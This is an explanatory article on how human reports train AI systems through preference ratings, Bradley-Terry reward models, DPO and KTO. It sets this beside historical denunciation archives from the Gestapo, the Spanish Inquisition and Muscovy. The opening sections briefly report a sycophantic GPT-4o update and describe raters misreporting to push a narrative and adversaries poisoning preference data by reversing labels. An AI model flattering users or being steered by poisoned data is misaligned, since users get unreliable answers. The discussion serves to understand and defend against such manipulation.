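# Reliability and Manipulation of Human Reports Used to Train AI

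## What is a human report, and how does it train a machine?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from human reports or act on them. Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better, and some government agencies use software to help prioritize calls from the public. The people who make these reports sometimes have a stake in the result, which can distort what they report. Police forces and religious courts, which have relied on information from the public for centuries, have faced the same problem, and historians have used their surviving files to study who reported whom and why.

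A man writes to the police that his neighbour sells stolen bicycles from a garage. A woman asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of a home office from her taxes, reads the answer and clicks the thumbs-down button under it. Both are making reports, though the letter may lead to an arrest and the click at most slightly shifts how the chatbot answers other people later. Neither recipient can tell from the report alone whether the complaint is justified. The police have not seen inside the garage, and the company does not know from a click whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome.

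A report is any statement that a person submits to a system about an answer, a post or another person, so ratings, flags and tips all count. The letter about the bicycles is also a denunciation, which *Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann, 2017) defines as one person's report of another's wrongdoing to the authorities. The denouncer is usually not the victim. A label is a report stored as the correct answer for a training example. If the company files the tax answer under "bad", that word is the label, and it does not record what the woman had in mind when she clicked.

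A training signal is the information that determines which outputs a learning system will produce more or less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving a model a prompt, rating its responses according to several reward signals, and updating the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, one of the signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

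### Four sources of error

The simplest way for a report to go wrong is an honest mistake. The neighbour may have seen a man repairing bicycles for friends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in chatbot training, a rater (a person who judges a model's outputs) may reward a confident but wrong answer. Raters also work under time pressure and from instructions that do not cover every case.

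Low effort produces a different kind of error. A rater with hundreds of comparisons to finish can click without reading, or read only the first lines. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists "prefix bias" among the known faults of preference data, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the rater's choice. Raters who skim would show this bias, but so would careful readers who were won over by a good opening.

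In strategic misreporting, a person knowingly gives a false report to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Each rater has a private scoring rule for answers. An honest rater's choices follow that rule, while a strategic rater chooses as if they held a different one, to steer the finished model closer to what they really want. In one of the paper's examples, a rater systematically misreports so that a chatbot will repeat a political or social narrative they favour. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting.

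Finally, an outsider may attack the data. Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns, and the attacker need not be a rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their work on strategic raters with research in which an adversary manipulates a fraction of the samples, for instance by reversing the recorded preferences. A strategic rater wants a particular outcome, so a designer can try to set rules that make honesty the rater's best choice. If an attacker wants only to do damage, the designer has to limit how much harm any batch of bad data can do.

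Two reasonable raters can prefer different answers without either being in error, so disagreement does not belong on this list. Whether a report is false depends on the question. If the company asks which answer is factually correct, a report is false when it picks the wrong one, but if the company asks which answer the rater prefers, the report is false only when it misstates that preference. Interfaces with a single thumb under each answer don't make clear which question the user is answering, so the truth of a click is harder to establish than the truth of a letter about stolen bicycles.

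### Motive and truth

Whether a report is selfish or sincere does not determine whether it is true, since both kinds are sometimes true and sometimes false.

| | The content is true | The content is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The reporter only wants to inform** | A neighbour reports a burglary she watched. A user marks down an answer that contains a wrong date. | A neighbour mistakes a man who has lost his keys for a burglar. A user marks down a correct answer because it sounded unsure. |
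| **The reporter wants something from the outcome** | A shopkeeper reports a rival's real tax fraud. A party member flags a real error in an answer about the party. | A shopkeeper invents a fraud. A party member reports an accurate but unflattering answer as an error. |

A strategic report depends on what the reporter expects it to bring about, and it can be true or false. For example, a shopkeeper might truthfully report a rival's fraud but would have kept quiet about a friend's. A collection of such reports would give a distorted picture of who commits fraud, since rivals would appear in it far more often than friends. Checking whether each report is true would not remove this distortion.

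Bergemann argues that most people who denounce others to repressive states are self-interested, though people often presume otherwise because denouncers are rarely victims. The authorities still benefit, because some of the self-serving reports are true and lead to real offenders, as the state defines them.

Whistleblower law draws the same distinction. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects people who report breaches of EU law. According to a summary by the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, reporters must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but they don't lose protection for an honest mistake or a bad motive. The test therefore concerns the reporter's belief, and a well-meaning employee who passes on a rumour without any grounds may fail it. Someone training a model has much less information for judging a report, because a person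 who clicks a button doesn't state their grounds.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to use human reports to shape a model's behaviour. Developers do not need it for everything, since a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and AI models now supply some of the judgements that people once made. But no program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, and Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

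The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer gives it a prompt, collects two answers and asks a rater to pick the better one, which is called a preference comparison. Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer one answer, sometimes on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the result to a winner and a loser. Doing so prevents raters from exaggerating the strength of their preferences, but it also discards information from honest raters.

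Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that assigns a numerical score to any answer. Nobody has told the raters to produce scores, so the developer needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

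If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good, because the winner of a comparison may be the less bad of two wrong answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than a measuring device.

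Training consists of adjusting the scores until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, or loss,

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}},$$

and changes the reward model to make the average loss smaller. Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A three points and answer B none. A rater who picks A adds a loss of about 0.05, and a rater who picks B adds about 3.05. The second choice also pulls on the scores about twenty times as hard as the first. This is sensible if the rater has noticed something that earlier raters missed. It is less welcome if the rater is lying, but the loss contains no term for the reason behind a choice.

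The formula allows for some error because it treats choices as noisy, but how well this works depends on the source of the error. If 80 of 100 raters honestly pick A and the rest pick B, the fitted gap between the scores is about 1.39 points. If 20 of the 100, drawn at random, click without reading, A gets about 74 choices and the gap shrinks to 1.05. If the same 20 all pick B on purpose, A gets about 64 and the gap falls to 0.58. Random clicking can narrow the gap but on average never reverses it, however many raters do it. But if 40 randomly drawn raters deliberately pick B, A gets only about 48 choices and B comes out ahead.

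In the last step, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

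where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model at the start. The second term measures how far the two models' answers have diverged, and $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it has seen. By this stage the raters have gone home. The reward model stands in for them on prompts that none of them ever read, so a habit they showed in one set of comparisons can affect answers on quite different subjects.

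Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry formula, but computes an answer's score from the language model itself. The score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. Raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's therefore trains the language model directly.

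Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also drops the requirement for pairs and needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Dropping pairs makes many more reports usable, because most feedback in practice is a single thumbs up or down, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It also changes who the reporters are. Lambert describes paid raters who work from long instructions and whose first batches of data are used partly for calibration. A member of the public who clicks a thumb has had no such preparation, and the company may know little about what that person wants.

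### Trigger, input and label

In enforcement, where an authority or a platform acts against people who break rules, a report can be a trigger, an input or a label. A trigger sets off an action such as an inspection. An input is one of the facts from which software calculates a score. A label is the outcome that the software learned to predict. Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, provides an example of each.

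When someone calls Allegheny County's child-protection hotline to allege neglect, the call triggers a decision by staff about whether to investigate. To help them decide, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each case a score from one to twenty. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the tool, then new, drew on more than 100 variables, including a family's previous involvement with child welfare. That involvement may have begun with an earlier call, in which case the old report has become an input to the new score.

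The first version of the tool also used reports as labels. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), one of the tool's two models predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years of a report that the county had decided not to investigate. The county later stopped predicting repeat reports and kept only the prediction of whether it would remove a child from home. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) states that a high score for a repeat report could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

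A false report does different damage in each role. As a trigger, it may put a family through a distressing visit, but the investigator may then discover the error. As an input, it can raise a score years later, when nobody remembers the original call, although a hundred other variables dilute its effect. As a label, it is harder to notice, because developers test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels. If the labels are complaints, a model that has learned which families attract complaints will look accurate. To find the fault, someone has to compare the labels with evidence from another source.

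### Why archives of denunciations are useful

Evidence of this kind is scarce for AI training. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Outside researchers can therefore rarely find out who the raters were, what they stood to gain or whether anyone checked their choices, although they can find out the same things about the accusers in some centuries-old denunciations.

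Bergemann's Russian material, for example, covers 453 surviving denunciations from 1600 to 1649. Subjects of the tsar could declare that they knew of treason, and the local official then had to open an inquiry. The denunciations come with various combinations of testimony, reports to Moscow and final decisions, so a reader can often see what investigators concluded. Some denouncers who admitted to lying also gave their reasons, such as spite or drunkenness. Bergemann doubts how reliable these explanations are, but no log of thumbs-down clicks contains anything similar. Other historians have used the files of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, in the same way.

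Archives can also reveal the effect of incentives. Many of the Russian denouncers were prisoners who believed a denunciation might get them released, while others were free and could expect no reward from the state. The Spanish Inquisition for a time promised protection to converts from Judaism who came forward and told everything they knew, including about other people, but withdrew the promise in 1500. Its notaries recorded denunciations in the Soria district before and after that date. Historians can use such records to compare reports made under different incentives, which is difficult in a dataset where every rater works under the same contract.

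The files have serious gaps. None of the 554 Soria complaints includes the outcome of an investigation, and only 65 of those that Bergemann analysed give the occupations of both parties. A fire in Moscow in 1626 destroyed almost all the earlier Russian case files. The verdicts that survive came from officials who sometimes used torture, and Bergemann warns that they are unlikely to have caught every falsehood. An investigator's finding is a second report on the same events, from someone with different information and interests.

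## How often did informants report for private ends?

Bergemann's view that most denouncers are self-interested is hard to test, because few archives hold both a report and the reason behind it. The files of the Gestapo in Düsseldorf are among the best available. The office kept files on people who came to its notice for political reasons, and about 70% of those files survive. The German sociologist Reinhard Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, sampled 825 cases from 1933 to 1944 and recorded how each one started.

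Reports from the public started 213 of the cases, or 26%, more than any other source. Other police and control organisations contributed 139 cases, the Gestapo's own observations and its informers 127, and statements made under interrogation 110. Smaller numbers came from government offices, Nazi organisations and firms, and Mann found no origin for 103 cases. Only seven of the 213 reports from the public were anonymous, while 110 were oral and 71 were written.

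Mann thought the true share was at least a third. A resident could mention a suspicion to someone collecting donations for a Nazi charity, and the collector would tell a superior, who would write to the Gestapo. Other files open with a stock phrase such as "as has been learned here", and Mann counted those cases as the Gestapo's own observation if he found nothing more. If every case credited to Nazi organisations or to the Gestapo's own observation had begun with a member of the public, the share would be 48%. That assumption is extreme, since the police did sometimes see things for themselves.

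### The missing motives

Mann also sorted the 213 reports by motive. He judged that 80 served to settle a private conflict and that 50 came from loyalty to the regime. The other 83 have no recorded motive. Mann concluded that most reports were private, but this depends on the 83. If a fraction $q$ of them had private motives, the private share of all reports is

$$s = \frac{80 + 83q}{213}.$$

| Assumption about the 83 unknown motives | Private share of all 213 reports |
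|---|---|
| None was private | 38% |
| One in three was private | 51% |
| The mix was the same as among the 130 known motives | 62% |
| All were private | 77% |

Private reports were the majority unless at least 57 of the 83 unknown cases were political, which would make those cases very different from the known ones.

The cases where the motive is unknown may well have been different. An officer who was dropping a case had good reason to record that the accuser was a jealous neighbour, because the jealousy explained his decision. He had less need to ask about the informant's motive when a report led to a conviction. Political motives could therefore be more common among the unknown cases, but so could private motives that nobody looked into.

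The recorded motives are also uncertain, since everyone the police questioned had an interest in the answer. In *Verhaltensmuster von Frauen im NS Alltag (1933-1945)*, Joshi (2002) examined 465 files from the same archive, focusing on wives who denounced their husbands. The wives presented themselves as dutiful citizens who could no longer bear their husbands' hostility to the state. The husbands replied that their wives wanted revenge or had found another man. Often nobody else had heard the alleged remarks, so the officer had to choose between the two accounts.

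### What the quarrels were about

Disputes between people living in the same building produced 28 of Mann's 80 private reports, and family quarrels produced another 15. Business rivalry accounted for six, trouble at work for five and other economic reasons for seven. The remaining 19 were a mixture. More than half of the private reports therefore came from disputes between neighbours or relatives, who knew enough about one another to make an accusation believable.

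In July 1935 a caller told the Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers searched his flat the same day, found the leaflet in a sofa and arrested the man and his wife, who both denied knowing about it. The next day a man, later identified as the wife's lover, telephoned to say that he had planted the leaflet out of revenge. He had written it himself, hidden it during a visit and reported the couple under a false name, hoping to get the husband out of the way. He had not expected the police to arrest the wife too. He gave himself up only when he realised that the police were about to identify him. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

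The search in this case appeared to confirm the report because the same man had made the call and planted what the police found in the sofa. If the police had arrested only the husband, the lover would have had no reason to confess.

Other private reports contained some truth. In 1937 a man accused a former friend, a onetime painter who now owned a successful pub, of drawing caricatures, including one of Hitler. After twelve days in a Gestapo prison, the painter admitted making the drawings but said he had done so before the Nazis took power. The accuser had been the lover of the painter's aunt, who left him after he embezzled money and then testified against him in court. He was right about who drew the pictures, and the date he gave, 1934, made them a crime. In another case a lodger complained that her landlords had cut off her electricity to stop her hearing a Nazi May Day broadcast. They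 had cut it off, but they did so during a dispute over her private life, after giving her notice.

Mann says most of the private reports were knowingly false, but he gives no count. The police made many of these judgments themselves, and when a spiteful report led to a conviction, the spite might not have been recorded. The proportion of false reports among the 80 could therefore be higher than the proportion among all privately motivated reports.

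Some selfish reports were accurate and did terrible harm. Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action* describes a judge's wife in Frankfurt who resented her husband's friendship with two Jewish girls and wanted the Gestapo to deport them. Neither the Gestapo nor the residents' registration office had listed the girls as Jews. According to the head of the Jewish section in Frankfurt, his office learned of them only through a spoken report and a telephone call. Both girls were deported east on the next transport. Better verification would have saved the building worker from arrest, but it would only have made the girls' deportation more certain.

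### What false reports cost

An officer could spend days on a false report before he discovered that there was no political case. Mann found many furious notes about this in the files. In 1941 the director of a metals research institute accused an engineer of treason for copying secret papers, but the two men were fighting over the patent rights to the engineer's invention. The Gestapo filled two volumes of more than a hundred pages each before it dropped the case, then sent the engineer a letter saying it had informed various people of the outcome. Joshi describes some files of 20 pages in which 15 or more pages deal with the real motive for a spouse's report.

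The accused suffered more. The Gestapo dropped most cases with an obviously unpolitical background, but it first arrested a quarter of the people reported for personal reasons and held them for three days on average. If that share applies to the 80 private reports in the sample, there were about 20 arrests. Many others received a postcard telling them to appear at eight in the evening "to answer some questions", and they did not know whether they would go home afterwards.

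This fear was partly useful to the regime. Mann argues that even baseless reports added to social control, because people who had been interrogated, or knew someone who had, became more careful. Mallmann describes private denunciation as something the Gestapo tolerated, since it raised the detection rate and helped the police seem to be everywhere. Officers disliked the wasted hours, but because the Gestapo also wanted to be feared, it had less reason to stop the reports than if it had wanted only to find offenders.

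### Attempts to curb private reports

The Nazi leadership wanted reports but complained about the ones it got. In April 1934 Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that every German had the right to report matters to Hitler or the party without having to answer for it. By July the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, was telling the state governments to end denunciation, which he called unworthy of the German people. But a 1937 law required civil servants to report anything that might endanger the state or the party, even if they learned of it off duty.

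The same contradiction appeared again in September 1939. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, called for a "people's reporting service" to make the whole population watchful. Two days after the war began, he had also instructed officers to sternly warn people who made unjustified or exaggerated reports for personal reasons, and to send the malicious ones to a concentration camp. According to Mallmann, the plan for the reporting service included penalties for people who failed to pass on information, and the government dropped the plan that year because it feared undermining national solidarity.

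Reports in Mann's sample still rose from 1939 and peaked in 1941. In February of that year Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, ordered all its offices to examine closely the motives of people who reported their relatives, above all their spouses. The order followed an especially blatant case and was meant to prevent the jailing of innocent people whose husbands or wives wanted grounds for divorce. The problem had not gone away by November 1944, when the justice minister, Otto Thierack, reminded judges that the state did not routinely expect people to breach the trust of a marriage. Joshi reports that Thierack also told them not to treat one spouse's denunciation of the other as automatic grounds for divorce.

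Figures from Cologne suggest that the threats of punishment were rarely carried out by then. A University of Oregon summary of research by the historian Eric Johnson lists 706 cases of false accusation before the Cologne District Court between 1933 and 1945, and prosecutions almost stopped when the war began. Such figures reflect police priorities as well as people's behaviour, according to the summary, and the Gestapo could have dealt with some false accusers without a trial. But Mann's cases show a similar contrast. The lover with the leaflet went to prison in 1935, while the institute director in the 1941 case apparently received no penalty.

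### Wives who denounced their husbands

Some of the wives in Joshi's files were not petty, though the term "private motive" can make them sound so. In June 1939, a woman whom Joshi calls Frau Hof went to the Düsseldorf police. Her husband had beaten her for years and once broken her leg with a bucket. She described this at length before writing "and now to the main point", which was that he was left-wing and cursed the government. The Gestapo concluded that she wanted to be rid of a violent husband and that no witness supported the political charge.

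Frau Hof nevertheless got something from her visit. The officers did not arrest her husband, but they made him promise to behave, fined him ten Reichsmarks for an unlicensed pistol she had handed in, and started an inquiry with the health authorities about his venereal disease. The political charge had brought the state into a marriage it might otherwise have ignored. Marszolek, in *Denunziation in Deutschland 1933 bis 1949*, compares a similar case with a 1757 petition to the French king, in which a coachman's wife described her husband's brutality and added that he wanted to roast her heart and eat it. In such reports, an exaggerated or invented charge may draw official attention when the authorities have no procedure for the true complaint.

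Joshi found 15 cases of wives denouncing husbands, 11 of them under the law against "malicious gossip", which made critical remarks about the state or party a crime. She uses these cases to dispute Johnson's claim that such denunciations were a myth. They show that some wives did denounce their husbands, but we can't tell from them how often this happened, because after a first random round she deliberately looked for more cases involving wives. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, disputes the wider idea that denunciation was typically female. Women made only about 16% of the malicious-gossip reports in Krefeld, 19% in Lower Franconia and 25% in the Palatinate. He suggests that wives may sometimes have left the reporting to the head of the family.

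Whether the police cared about a private motive also depended on the accused. Joshi found that an "Aryan" husband might escape with a warning if his wife was the only witness, especially if he had a clean record or had served in the army. A Jewish or Polish husband could expect harsh treatment even when the officers recognised the private motive and could not prove the offence.

### How far did reports drive the terror?

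Mallmann gives much higher figures than Mann does for certain offences. Studies of four regions found that private reports lay behind 55% to 80% of charges for malicious gossip, listening to foreign radio, forbidden contact with foreigners and sexual relations between Jews and "Aryans". The police had few other ways to learn of such offences, because remarks made over dinner left no evidence and Prussia had one Gestapo officer for every 25,000 people in 1935. Gellately's *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* describes the view of several historians that ordinary citizens who volunteered information played a crucial part in everyday terror.

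Part of the gap between these figures and Mann's 26% comes from the choice of files. Joshi points out that Mann left out eleven of the archive's 52 categories, including Jews and foreign workers. From the rest, he took every file in some small categories but only one in ten in large ones such as the Communist Party, so his percentages may not hold for the whole archive. Reports were especially important against the groups he left out. Another University of Oregon summary, of Gellately's data on friendly relations between Germans and Polish workers, shows that voluntary reports were the largest source of information in almost all the regions he sampled.

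Classification explains some of the rest, because three historians treated much the same wording in three different ways. Gellately found that 57% of the cases against Jews in his Würzburg files had begun with the public, but he included those opening with vague phrases about information received. Joshi thinks this overcounts cases that began with the public, since officers seldom named themselves as the source of an observation. In her own count, she recorded cases with the phrase "as has been learned here" separately, as lacking exact information.

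Dörner objects that the files leave out the people who did not inform. In 1937 the Gestapo recorded 17,168 reports of malicious gossip across Germany, or about one for every 4,000 inhabitants. Dörner argues that hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks must have gone unreported, so most of the people who heard them kept quiet. Some agreed with what they had heard. Others feared what would happen to the speaker's family, or that the neighbours would shun them, or that the speaker's relatives would take revenge. A historian who reads only police files reads mostly about informants and can easily forget that most people who heard such remarks did not report them.

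This is consistent with the high percentages. When the police cannot observe an offence, reports can start nearly all the cases even if witnesses report only one offence in fifty. Likewise, the 80 private reports in Düsseldorf are some evidence about the people who reported, but very little about how many residents would have used the Gestapo against a neighbour.

Dörner also argues that the state made denunciation possible. It quickly made grumbling a crime, opened offices where people could report it and decided what to do with each report. Communists and Catholics were overrepresented among the people accused of malicious gossip, and Nazi party members were underrepresented. Johnson's *Gender, race and the Gestapo* (1997) reaches a related conclusion from files in Krefeld and Cologne. Most elderly Germans in a survey said that they had broken Nazi laws, but few had come to the Gestapo's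 attention. The police usually let non-Jewish suspects off with a warning or passed them to the prosecutor, but they detained most Jewish suspects, even for trivial offences. Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, also criticises the picture of a "self-policing society" for neglecting the regime's repression.

Dörner and Johnson are persuasive about responsibility. A neighbour's letter could start a case, but the Gestapo decided whether it ended in a warning or a camp. Their argument does little to weaken Mann's finding about motives. Mallmann, whom Dörner criticises for underestimating the Gestapo, agrees with Mann that most people who made reports were pursuing private conflicts. Mallmann adds that such reports were too random and unreliable for the Gestapo's main task. They revealed careless remarks and forbidden friendships but rarely conspiracies, which members hid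 from their neighbours. To find conspiracies, the police recruited informers inside the opposition, often by putting pressure on prisoners.

### Soviet letters, civil wars and Russia since 2022

Soviet citizens also used denunciation for private ends. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, who studied letters to the authorities from the 1930s, describes people denouncing neighbours in overcrowded flats in the hope of getting their rooms. A review of her book *Everyday Stalinism* on the history website Not Even Past adds that people denounced others to remove personal enemies, and also denounced others first to protect themselves. Self-protection fits neither of Mann's two categories, because the motive is private but the reporter may have no quarrel with the accused.

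Vladimir Kozlov, who studied letters to the Soviet police from 1944 to 1953, separated "interested" denunciations, written for personal advantage, from "disinterested" ones. The two are hard to tell apart from a letter alone, since a writer who wanted someone's room had good reason to sound disinterested. People have also used a lack of self-interest as an excuse. London Review of Books' *Comparative Horrors*, a review of a collection of essays on denunciation, describes a director's letter defending a man who had criticised a colleague whom the university later dismissed. The director said the critic was a Communist acting on his beliefs and had no selfish motive, which made no difference to the consequences for the colleague.

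The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas found that private feuds are central to civil wars. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), he argues that an armed group needs to know who is helping the enemy and gets names from villagers, who have that knowledge but also have scores to settle. When the group kills someone villagers have named, the killing may look political but have begun with a quarrel over land or a broken engagement.

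Kalyvas also explains why people with grudges often stay silent. A villager weighs the benefit of denouncing someone against the risk that the victim's family will denounce them in turn to the other side. When both sides are equally strong in a village, this risk is high, so people keep quiet. When one side is clearly dominant but the other still has some supporters, informants are safer and the dominant side still has enemies to look for. Kalyvas therefore expected most targeted killing to happen in the second kind of village, and his evidence from the Argolid region of Greece in the 1940s broadly supported him. On this account, the number of denunciations is a poor guide to the number of grudges, because it also depends on whether the accused can retaliate.

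Denunciation has become common again in Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Laws passed that March allow the courts to punish people for "discrediting" the army or spreading "false information" about it, so a private conversation can lead to a criminal case. In Penza, pupils secretly recorded a teacher criticising the invasion, and a court convicted her. In November 2024 a Moscow court sentenced the paediatrician Nadezhda Buyanova to five and a half years in prison after a patient's mother accused her of calling Russian soldiers legitimate targets. Buyanova denied saying it, and the prosecution had no recording of the conversation. Historians cannot yet measure how often these accusers had private motives, as Mann did for Düsseldorf, because they would need the investigators' notes on who the accusers were and what they wanted.

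## What happens to reports when they are rewarded or forced?

Some of the cases in Mann's Düsseldorf sample began with statements made under interrogation instead of reports from the public. A neighbour with a grudge and a prisoner under interrogation can both name someone out of self-interest. But the neighbour wants to hurt a particular person, while the prisoner wants to satisfy the interrogator and might be able to do that with almost any name.

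Bergemann builds two models on this difference. In the coercion model, the authority gives people a reason to report, usually the hope of escaping punishment and occasionally money or promotion, so they choose reports they expect to please it. Rewards also fall under this model because the authority is still steering people directly. In the volunteer model, the authority welcomes reports but offers nothing for them, so most people who come forward have a rival whom an investigation would hurt.

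One model predicts that volunteers will name people who live nearby, whom they know well and whose standing is close to their own, since these are the people they compete and quarrel with. It also predicts that they will usually name only one person, because most people have few enemies. The other model predicts that people under pressure will name more people, including near-strangers, and will favour the kind of offender the authority is looking for. Bergemann expects many false reports in both cases, but treats the models as ideal types that real systems mix. For example, a frightened person can still choose to name an enemy.

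### The Inquisition's promise

When an inquisitor reached a Spanish village in the 1480s, he read out an Edict of Grace. It promised that anyone who told him everything within a set period, usually 30 days, would escape trial and being burned at the stake. The offer mattered most to conversos, Christians of Jewish origin, who were the Inquisition's main targets. Silence was dangerous for them because the tribunal in Valencia convicted 99.4% of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530.

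The promise was largely false. In Valencia, 88% of those who cooperated under the edict later stood trial, because an inquisitor could decide that they had held something back and use their confessions against them. By 1500 this was widely known, and the Inquisition replaced the edict with an Edict of Faith, under which it asked for denunciations without offering protection. According to Bergemann, nothing else about the procedure changed.

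Bergemann compared the two periods in the Soria files after removing 86 denunciations by Jews, to whom the promise did not apply. This left 171 denunciations from before 1500 and 297 from 1500 to 1502.

| | Before 1500, with protection | From 1500, without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Target lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Denouncer knew the target well | 27% | 51% |
| Target was the same sex as the denouncer | 68% | 80% |
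| Charge concerned Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
| Target was already dead | 25% | 5% |
| Denouncer named more than one person | 23% | 13% |

Denunciations of dead people are the most telling evidence. Inquisitors wanted to hear about dead heretics and put them on trial, but a villager gained no advantage over a rival who had already died. Naming the dead was an easy way to look helpful. Early denouncers were also more likely to add that the accused was widely known as a bad Christian (9% against 1%). The six denouncers who admitted to an old enmity with the person they named all came forward after the protection had ended.

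There are other possible explanations. Only five denunciations survive from 1493 to 1499, so the comparison is between two batches of reports several years apart. In 1492, between the two, the Crown expelled all Jews who refused to convert, which may have left fewer Jewish customs to notice. The earliest inquisitors also heard decades of accumulated gossip, much of it second-hand and some of it about people long dead, so their successors would have had less to collect. This could explain part of the change even if motives stayed the same. Every measure moved in the direction Bergemann's models predict, which is good evidence for them, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of ending the promise from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

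It is also unknown which denouncers were conversos and which were Old Christians, because the notaries did not record it. Old Christians had little to fear and so little need of protection. Bergemann argues that most denouncers were conversos, partly because historians found this in Ciudad Real and Valencia, and partly because Old Christians would have had no reason to change their behaviour in 1500. In the second argument, Bergemann assumes that the promise caused the change. The Soria files also contain no outcomes, so they cannot show whether false reports became more or less common.

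### Prisoners in Muscovy

The Russian files do contain verdicts. Free people who denounced someone got no reward and risked being locked up along with the accused during the inquiry, while prisoners hoped that denouncing someone would get them out. Bergemann compared 234 denunciations by free people with 177 by prisoners, counting as prisoners 48 people who spoke up while officials were arresting or beating them. Investigators concluded that 74% of the prisoners' denunciations were fabricated, compared with 28% of those by free people.

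Of the prisoners, 32% never named a culprit, compared with 7% of free denouncers. An accusation without a name is useless to someone with a grudge, but it could stop a beating or win a hearing from a higher official. 46% of the prisoners demanded to give their evidence to the tsar in person, compared with 6% of free people. Prisoners were also more likely to name several people (18% compared with 3%). Among denouncers who admitted lying, 65% of the prisoners said they had wanted something from the authorities and 2% said they had acted out of spite. For free people, both figures were 18%.

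Bergemann concedes that prisoners may have been readier to lie than free people, whatever the incentive. The verdicts may also have been wrong, since officials may have distrusted anyone who spoke from a cell, and torture could have made honest denouncers retract true reports. But the bias in the verdicts would have to be very large. If prisoners invented reports no more often than free people did, and officials caught every lie, officials would have had to reject nearly two-thirds of the prisoners' true reports to arrive at 74%.

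The missing names are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's verdict. A dishonest character does not explain them well either, since a liar with an enemy would still have named that enemy. The incentive probably accounts for much of the difference, although the exact figure of 46 points is not very reliable.

Even when there was no reward, investigators judged more than a quarter of the free people's reports to be false. The tsar's government thought the problem serious enough that its Law Code of 1649 included three articles on punishing false denouncers.

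### Five weeks in Giaveno

A trial in the Italian village of Giaveno shows what happens to reports as pressure rises from day to day. In January 1335 the inquisitor Alberto de Castellario arrived to look for Waldensians, members of an ascetic Christian movement that the Church had declared heretical. Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev (2024), in *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, used the trial register to reconstruct who named whom and when. The register contains 829 denunciations, and 110 people gave evidence.

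De Castellario spent about ten days interviewing local priests and laypeople. On 29 January he gave anyone who knew of heretics three days to come forward, and he obtained a few names, mostly of people with no close tie to whoever named them. He then summoned twelve villagers, and the nine who appeared denied everything. On 4 February he tortured Iohannes Gauterii, who named 65 different people over two days, more than a quarter of all the names the inquisitor obtained. Two more men gave names under torture in the next three days. On 9 February Palmerius Goytrati, who had testified before, came back with a refreshed memory, according to the register, apparently without being tortured himself. From then on everyone who appeared gave names. The notary recorded torture only four times in the whole trial, but villagers who had already denied any involvement now also risked a perjury charge.

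Most of the new testimony repeated old names. The 829 denunciations covered only 239 supposed heretics, about three and a half each. In the final days the inquisitor heard mainly names he already had, and Estévez and colleagues think this is probably why he ended the trial. People tended to name those who had run away or whom the inquisitor had publicly summoned. Villelmus de Oddo, who had left the village, received the most denunciations, 44. Naming him did him little further harm, and he was not there to name anyone in return. Goytrati, who stayed, came second with 24.

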